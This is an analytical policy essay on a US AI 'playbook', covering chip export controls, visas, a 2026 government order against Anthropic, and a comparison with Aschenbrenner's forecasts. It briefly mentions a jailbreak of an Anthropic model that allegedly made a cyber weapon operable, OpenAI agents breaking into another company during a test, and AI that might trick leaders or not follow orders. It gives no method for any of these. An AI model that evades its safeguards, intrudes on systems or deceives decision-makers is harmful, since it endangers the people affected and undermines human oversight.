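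His third request was to steer the grants towards state-of-the-art AI chips, including the packaging method called CoWoS, which joins a processor closely to its memory. The results are mixed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had won a $6.6 billion grant, produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in Arizona in October 2025. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so Whitaker was right to include that step. But in August 2025 the government turned Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of almost 10 percent in the company. This was a rescue of a struggling manufacturer and had little to do with AI chips.

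### Visas

Whitaker calls research talent "the single largest advantage of the United States." About two-thirds of doctoral students in AI at American universities come from abroad, and 80 percent of them are still in the country five years after graduating. Many then wait years for permanent residence. The two main green card categories for skilled workers each cover about 40,000 people a year, including spouses and children, and no country's nationals may take more than 7 percent. Whitaker says that in 2023 an Indian with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years. The backlog was real, but the figure was already old, since it came from a 2018 Cato Institute article.

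Whitaker would exempt the strongest applicants in critical technologies from the green card caps. He would also exempt firms in those fields from the cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers. Officials would decide the last stage of a green card application within 45 days. He estimates that this would add only a few tens of thousands of immigrants a year once the backlog had cleared.

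Whitaker proposes thorough security vetting for people from adversary countries when they apply for a green card. He says this would happen before they could work in sensitive industries, but many researchers work in a lab for years on a temporary visa before they apply, so the vetting would often come too late.

Congress didn't pass the package in 2024 or 2025, and in September 2025 Trump moved in the opposite direction by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions. A large lab can pay that for a star researcher, but a start-up or a university will find it much harder. Of all the proposals for widening the lead, this package has fared worst, though it would cost the government least.

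### Did the chip rules work?

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Whitaker writes that these rules "have successfully prevented advanced AI chips from being exported to China." In an endnote, he includes the Nvidia A800, H100 and H200 among these chips.

Each of the three chips is a problem for the claim. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 rules and sold it legally in China until the 2023 update. Smugglers have traded the other two. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in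 2024. That range is too wide to support firm conclusions about the effect on Chinese labs, but even the low estimate would mean the controls were not completely successful.

Whitaker's recommendations suggest that enforcement was weak. He asks BIS to modernise the computer systems it uses to track exports and to add more affiliates of hostile governments to its blacklist so that buyers can't easily evade the controls.

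The government itself loosened the rules in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 and began to judge applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie explains. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. In May, however, BIS confirmed in guidance that chips for a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary also need a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

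### Cloud access and open weights

Whitaker saw two gaps in export controls where it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the power to intervene. A Chinese company could rent American chips over the internet instead of importing them, as the speech-recognition company iFlytek had done. And an American developer could sell a strong model abroad or publish its weights.

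Whitaker wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to have the power to restrict both rentals of American servers and exports of AI models, but to hold it in reserve. For now, renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American infrastructure and lets the United States monitor what they train there. If evaluations showed that models had powerful weapons capabilities, or that someone could easily add them, he wanted BIS to ban users from "countries of concern" from training such models on American servers and to prohibit exports of the models. The ENFORCE Act, a bill he cited, would have given BIS this authority, but it expired when that session of Congress ended in January 2025.

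Waiting makes sense for cloud access, because a provider can cut a customer off at any time. It is much riskier for open weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish the weights. BIS would therefore have to act before publication, which requires someone to test the model first and catch any dangerous capability that users might otherwise discover after release.

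The Biden administration tried a version of this power in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the playbook uses for testing. The rule didn't cover open-weight models, which are the harder part of the problem Whitaker raises. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

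### June 2026: the Anthropic order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

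The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June, the department allowed selected companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

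The episode supports Whitaker's complaint that the law was unclear. Using a model over the internet doesn't move its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access for this reason. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the settlement left the legal question open.

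It also shows what can go wrong with a reserve power. Whitaker wanted officials to act on an evaluation and to target hostile countries. Here they acted without a published standard, on a finding whose seriousness the two sides disputed, and the order also affected allies and Americans. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers would learn not to depend on American AI, which would weaken the United States' ability to set the terms.

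Even a ban limited to Chinese users would have posed the same difficulty for Anthropic, because a company can't exclude them without knowing who its users are. The playbook proposes identity checks for buyers of synthetic DNA but not for users of AI models. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, which put Whitaker's export policy in conflict with his talent policy. If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have had to develop its best models without many of the researchers he wants to attract.

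Other labs took notice of the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework for new models is now voluntary in name only. The administration has kept that framework secret, so it isn't clear which models it covers, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*. A secret approval process burdens companies as licensing would, but without rules they can plan around.

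### November 2026: the remote-access rule

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November is much closer to the playbook. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. By comparison, one leading American data centre already had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked sites, and those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

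The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Unlike the June order, it has a published text, a numerical threshold and a public comment period, and it names the countries it targets.

The rule doesn't close the whole gap. BIS (2026) says the rule targets data centres in third countries, whereas Whitaker's example was a Chinese company using chips in the United States. The rule also formally removed the Biden-era control on model weights, which was the government's only standing rule on exporting models. Five months earlier, the government had used an improvised order to control two models.

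### Where China stands

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. The gap in computing looks larger. China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in July, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Those 60 or so sites held only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing, and Chinese data centres may be harder to find, so the true gap could be smaller.

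The controls probably helped to create that gap in computing, but the models are close enough to suggest that the controls delayed China by months rather than years. The cloud loophole, which stayed open for more than two years after the playbook appeared, probably weakened the controls. Whitaker favored leaving it open because the United States could watch what foreign companies trained on American servers, but that reason is much weaker when the servers are in Malaysia.

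His plan for open weights has held up less well. He assumed that the models worth controlling would be American and that BIS could therefore keep them from China. But BIS cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, and a ban on American open-weight models would now give developers around the world even more reason to build on Chinese ones.

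## Comparison with "Situational Awareness" and responses to the playbook

Whitaker took his power forecast, and much of his case for securing the labs, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays published a month before the playbook. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how people might control AI systems far smarter than themselves. The company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Goldman's 2025 profile in *Fortune*, he says the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies this. He launched a hedge fund when the essays came out. By early 2026 it held large stakes in power and computing companies (Goldman 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*), so he stands to profit if his forecast of soaring demand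 is right.

### AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner thinks it "strikingly plausible" that AI models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He bases this on counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and that better algorithms provide a further gain of the same size. At those rates, each gives a hundredfold gain over four years, and together they give a 10,000-fold gain. He forecasts a gain of about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which assumes faster growth than those rates. He then adds the gains from letting a model use tools and work through long tasks, which he expects to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

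Aschenbrenner argues by analogy that more compute will give models an expert's abilities. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another scale-up of the same size to bring an equally large jump in ability. He admits that comparing models with people this way is "highly imperfect".

Aschenbrenner also forecasts what follows AGI. Once models can do AI research, he argues, labs could run hundreds of millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He expects this "intelligence explosion" to produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, by 2030. Whitaker also expects AI to pass the human level, but he leaves out this feedback loop. The omission matters more than any difference over dates, because an agency can test each generation of models and adjust its rules if the generations arrive a year or two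 apart, but is unlikely to keep up if ten years of progress arrive in one.

### The government project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change opinion in Washington. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not need to formally nationalise the labs, which could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

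He insists that this is mainly a prediction, but he also argues for it. He doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese spies once stealing its model became their top priority. He doesn't want a chief executive to have sole command of what he thinks will be the most powerful weapon in the world. And he fears that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could slow down.

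By December 2026 the labs hadn't merged. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company during a test, which is close to the kind of shock Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the U.S. government didn't take over the labs in response. His deadline is still a year or two away. The idea spread quickly, though. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his essays with bringing it into the mainstream, and notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

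The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* identifies three things his proposal depends on: rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes, and AI that people can still control. The third is the most awkward for him, because a government takeover would settle who gives the AI orders, which helps little if the AI doesn't follow them.

### What Whitaker borrowed

Whitaker cites Aschenbrenner for a table of test scores, the power series and the weakness of lab security. The table, which Whitaker also credits to OpenAI, compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human test-takers. GPT-4's gains are large but uneven. It reached the 99th percentile in the US Biology Olympiad, up from GPT-3.5's 32nd, but only the 51st in advanced-placement calculus, up from the 3rd.

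Whitaker's argument on security owes much more to Aschenbrenner than the citation shows. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner had already argued that algorithmic secrets matter more than model weights for now, and that protecting them matters more than controlling chip exports. Unlike Whitaker, he also quantified the comparison. He guesses that American secrets could help a Chinese lab as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, while chip controls perhaps triple what the lab pays for compute. In the second guess, he treats the controls as a price increase, but a lab may be unable to get enough chips at any price.

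Aschenbrenner also gives a reason for compulsory security that Whitaker could have used. If strict security slowed a lab's research by 10 percent, a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors, so none of them would want to go first. But if they all adopted it, the country would keep most of its research speed and stop giving away the results.

Some smaller details appear in both works, such as the economist Bryan Caplan's lost bet that no AI would soon get an A on his exams. Whitaker may not have taken them from Aschenbrenner, since an AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what was already common wisdom inside the labs. But Aschenbrenner had written for Works in Progress, the magazine Whitaker helped to found, and his acknowledgments thank Whitaker "for publishing help". These connections are a reason not to treat the playbook as independent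 confirmation of the essays.

Whitaker borrowed from the stronger part of Aschenbrenner's work, the forecasts on computing and energy. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds these more convincing than the forecasts on political coalitions. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI model Claude checked the predictions in March. The clearest miss was AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the check was $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two isn't so bad.

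### Ordinary agencies or a national project

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the government project by dismissing most plans for AI governance as a category error. His examples include safety standards and "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics". A month later, Whitaker proposed both, with at least $100 million for the academic computing. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner asks members of the progress studies movement how they would make the government project effective. Whitaker, who comes from that movement, addressed the more modest question of how to make the Commerce Department effective.

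Whitaker's plan relies on existing agencies and export law. He comes closest to Aschenbrenner's project when he remarks that the government might need "a new agency or coordinating body" to combine the knowledge of the Commerce and Energy departments, the military and the intelligence agencies.

The choice between the two plans depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation may be appropriate if progress is slower than he expects. Whitaker designed his measures to do little harm if progress is slow, whereas a national project would have spent enormous sums and merged competing companies unnecessarily. That is a strong reason to prefer the playbook while the pace of progress remains uncertain.

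It is a weaker reason if the intelligence explosion happens. Aschenbrenner imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the model. Whitaker's evaluations could produce the ambiguous result, but he doesn't say who would decide.

The two plans are closer on security than they first appear. Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy podcast that labs approaching AGI would eventually need better security than the Manhattan Project had. For Aschenbrenner, security at that level means data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers who work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He cites a security expert's estimate that even if a lab did everything a private company can, China could probably still steal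 its model weights. If the expert is right, Whitaker's last stage of security needs much of the government project that he leaves out.

### What happens after America wins?

Jakub Kraus asked Whitaker the hardest questions on that podcast in November 2024. He mentioned Whitaker's job at an AI investment fund but didn't name the fund.

Kraus asked what would happen if the United States built AGI first. He pointed out that AI was already speeding up its own development. Amazon said its coding agent had saved 4,500 years of developers' work, and Google was using AI to design chips. He argued that if AGI brought as much change in a few years as the world has seen since 1800, the period before other countries caught up could be very unstable.

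Whitaker replied that other countries wouldn't catch up easily, because the leading companies and most of the talent were in America. If the labs are secure, this is a reasonable answer to who gets there first, but it doesn't explain how the world would stay stable afterwards.

Competition between American labs also weakens Whitaker's claim that a lead over China gives time to work on controlling AI. A lab that pauses to study a worrying test result may lose its customers to another American lab. Aschenbrenner recognises this and says the labs would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he would merge them to make that possible. Whitaker keeps them separate and gives no official the power to slow them all down, so the country could be two years ahead of China without any lab feeling able to use even a month of that lead for safety work.

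Kraus also objected that a lead may not last, partly because methods spread. RAND has since supported his point about methods spreading. In a follow-up to its work on model weights, it calls the techniques behind AI progress "far harder to contain" because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Whitaker contrasted his fallback, cyberattacks on foreign data centres, with an option America had after 1945. It could have remained the only nuclear power by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb, but he thought that would have been far too violent.

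He would use cyberattacks only to stop military projects, and would let other countries develop AGI for civilian purposes. But he himself argues for testing frontier models because a general-purpose model may have military abilities its makers never intended. A foreign lab could train a model for business that turns out to help design weapons. The United States would then have to shut down nearly all foreign frontier training or accept that its rivals will get military AI, so Kraus's objection stands.

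### Several new weapons at once

Kraus then argued that AGI might bring several new weapons of mass destruction at once, while nuclear weapons brought only one. He mentioned large drone swarms and biological weapons that target people more precisely. He added that AI might trick a national leader into a disastrous decision, and pointed out that single individuals have sometimes prevented nuclear escalation. Even if the United States held back other countries' best systems for a while, he argued, somebody would work out the code over the following decades.

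Whitaker accepted that the situation would be precarious. He said the first countries to build AGI should invest in defences, such as vaccines against a wide range of possible bioweapons and systems like Israel's Iron Dome for stopping missiles and drones. They should also use AGI to back existing institutions, including the US military and international courts. He argued that the world already lives with a few countries that could destroy it, and manages the danger with diplomacy, arbitration and insurance. He worried most about change so fast that no new balance could form.

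Defences are the best part of this answer, but the playbook contains almost none. Whitaker proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and asks nuclear agencies to review their procedures, but he doesn't propose a vaccine programme or any defence against drones. Both take years to build, so a government that waits for AGI before starting will be late if Aschenbrenner's timetable is even roughly right.

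The comparison with today's world isn't very reassuring either. Kraus was asking about a risk that continues for decades, and a 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 40 percent over fifty years. Whitaker did less to answer this objection than Kraus's other two.

### When is trial and error safe?

The Center for AI Policy, which hosted the podcast, also published a written response, *A Playbook for AI* (2024). It agrees with most of Whitaker's principles but raises concerns about agencies that lack the money and, in many cases, the authority to carry them out. It urged Congress to pass two bills that would have made the AI Safety Institute and the academic computing programme permanent, but Congress passed neither before the session ended.

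The main disagreement is over AI companions. Whitaker had told Kraus that someone hearing about internet chat rooms in 1990 might have found them dystopian, and that people would develop sensible customs for companions as they have for phones at dinner. The response favors trial and error for recruiting government experts, where a failed scheme does little harm, but is "far warier" of it for products that imitate human intimacy. It notes that deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud had already outpaced efforts to stop them.

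Reversibility is a useful test for the rest of the playbook. Whitaker often wants the government to wait for evidence before it acts, which is sensible if it can later undo the damage. A bad visa rule is easy to change, but a habit that millions of people have formed is much harder to reverse, and a published model is impossible to recall.

### Does preparing for a race start one?

Critics have challenged Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States is in a race, though Kraus didn't challenge the same assumption in Whitaker's playbook. A passage in *chanamessinger's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no Chinese counterpart to Aschenbrenner's essays seems to exist and that going first ensures "that the game is played at all." A former colleague of Aschenbrenner's told Goldman that many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of "stoking the U.S.-China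 race".

Aschenbrenner's own writing gives these critics some support. In *Lock Down the Labs* he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of AGI, and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts to steal it. If so, an American campaign to win the race might persuade China to enter it.

The criticism applies to Whitaker too, though not to everything he proposes. His evidence that China was competing in 2024 is its investment in military AI and a few capable language models. This is good evidence of a rivalry, but not of a crash programme to build AGI. Still, better security at American labs and more visas for researchers don't threaten China, and they would be worthwhile even without a race. Chip controls are more provocative, and cyberattacks on data centres would be far more so.

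Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments. China might well refuse, since it would have to trust a promise from a much stronger rival. But the playbook contains no such offer, and Whitaker has said publicly that the winner could switch off the loser's data centres, which gives China a good reason to try to win.
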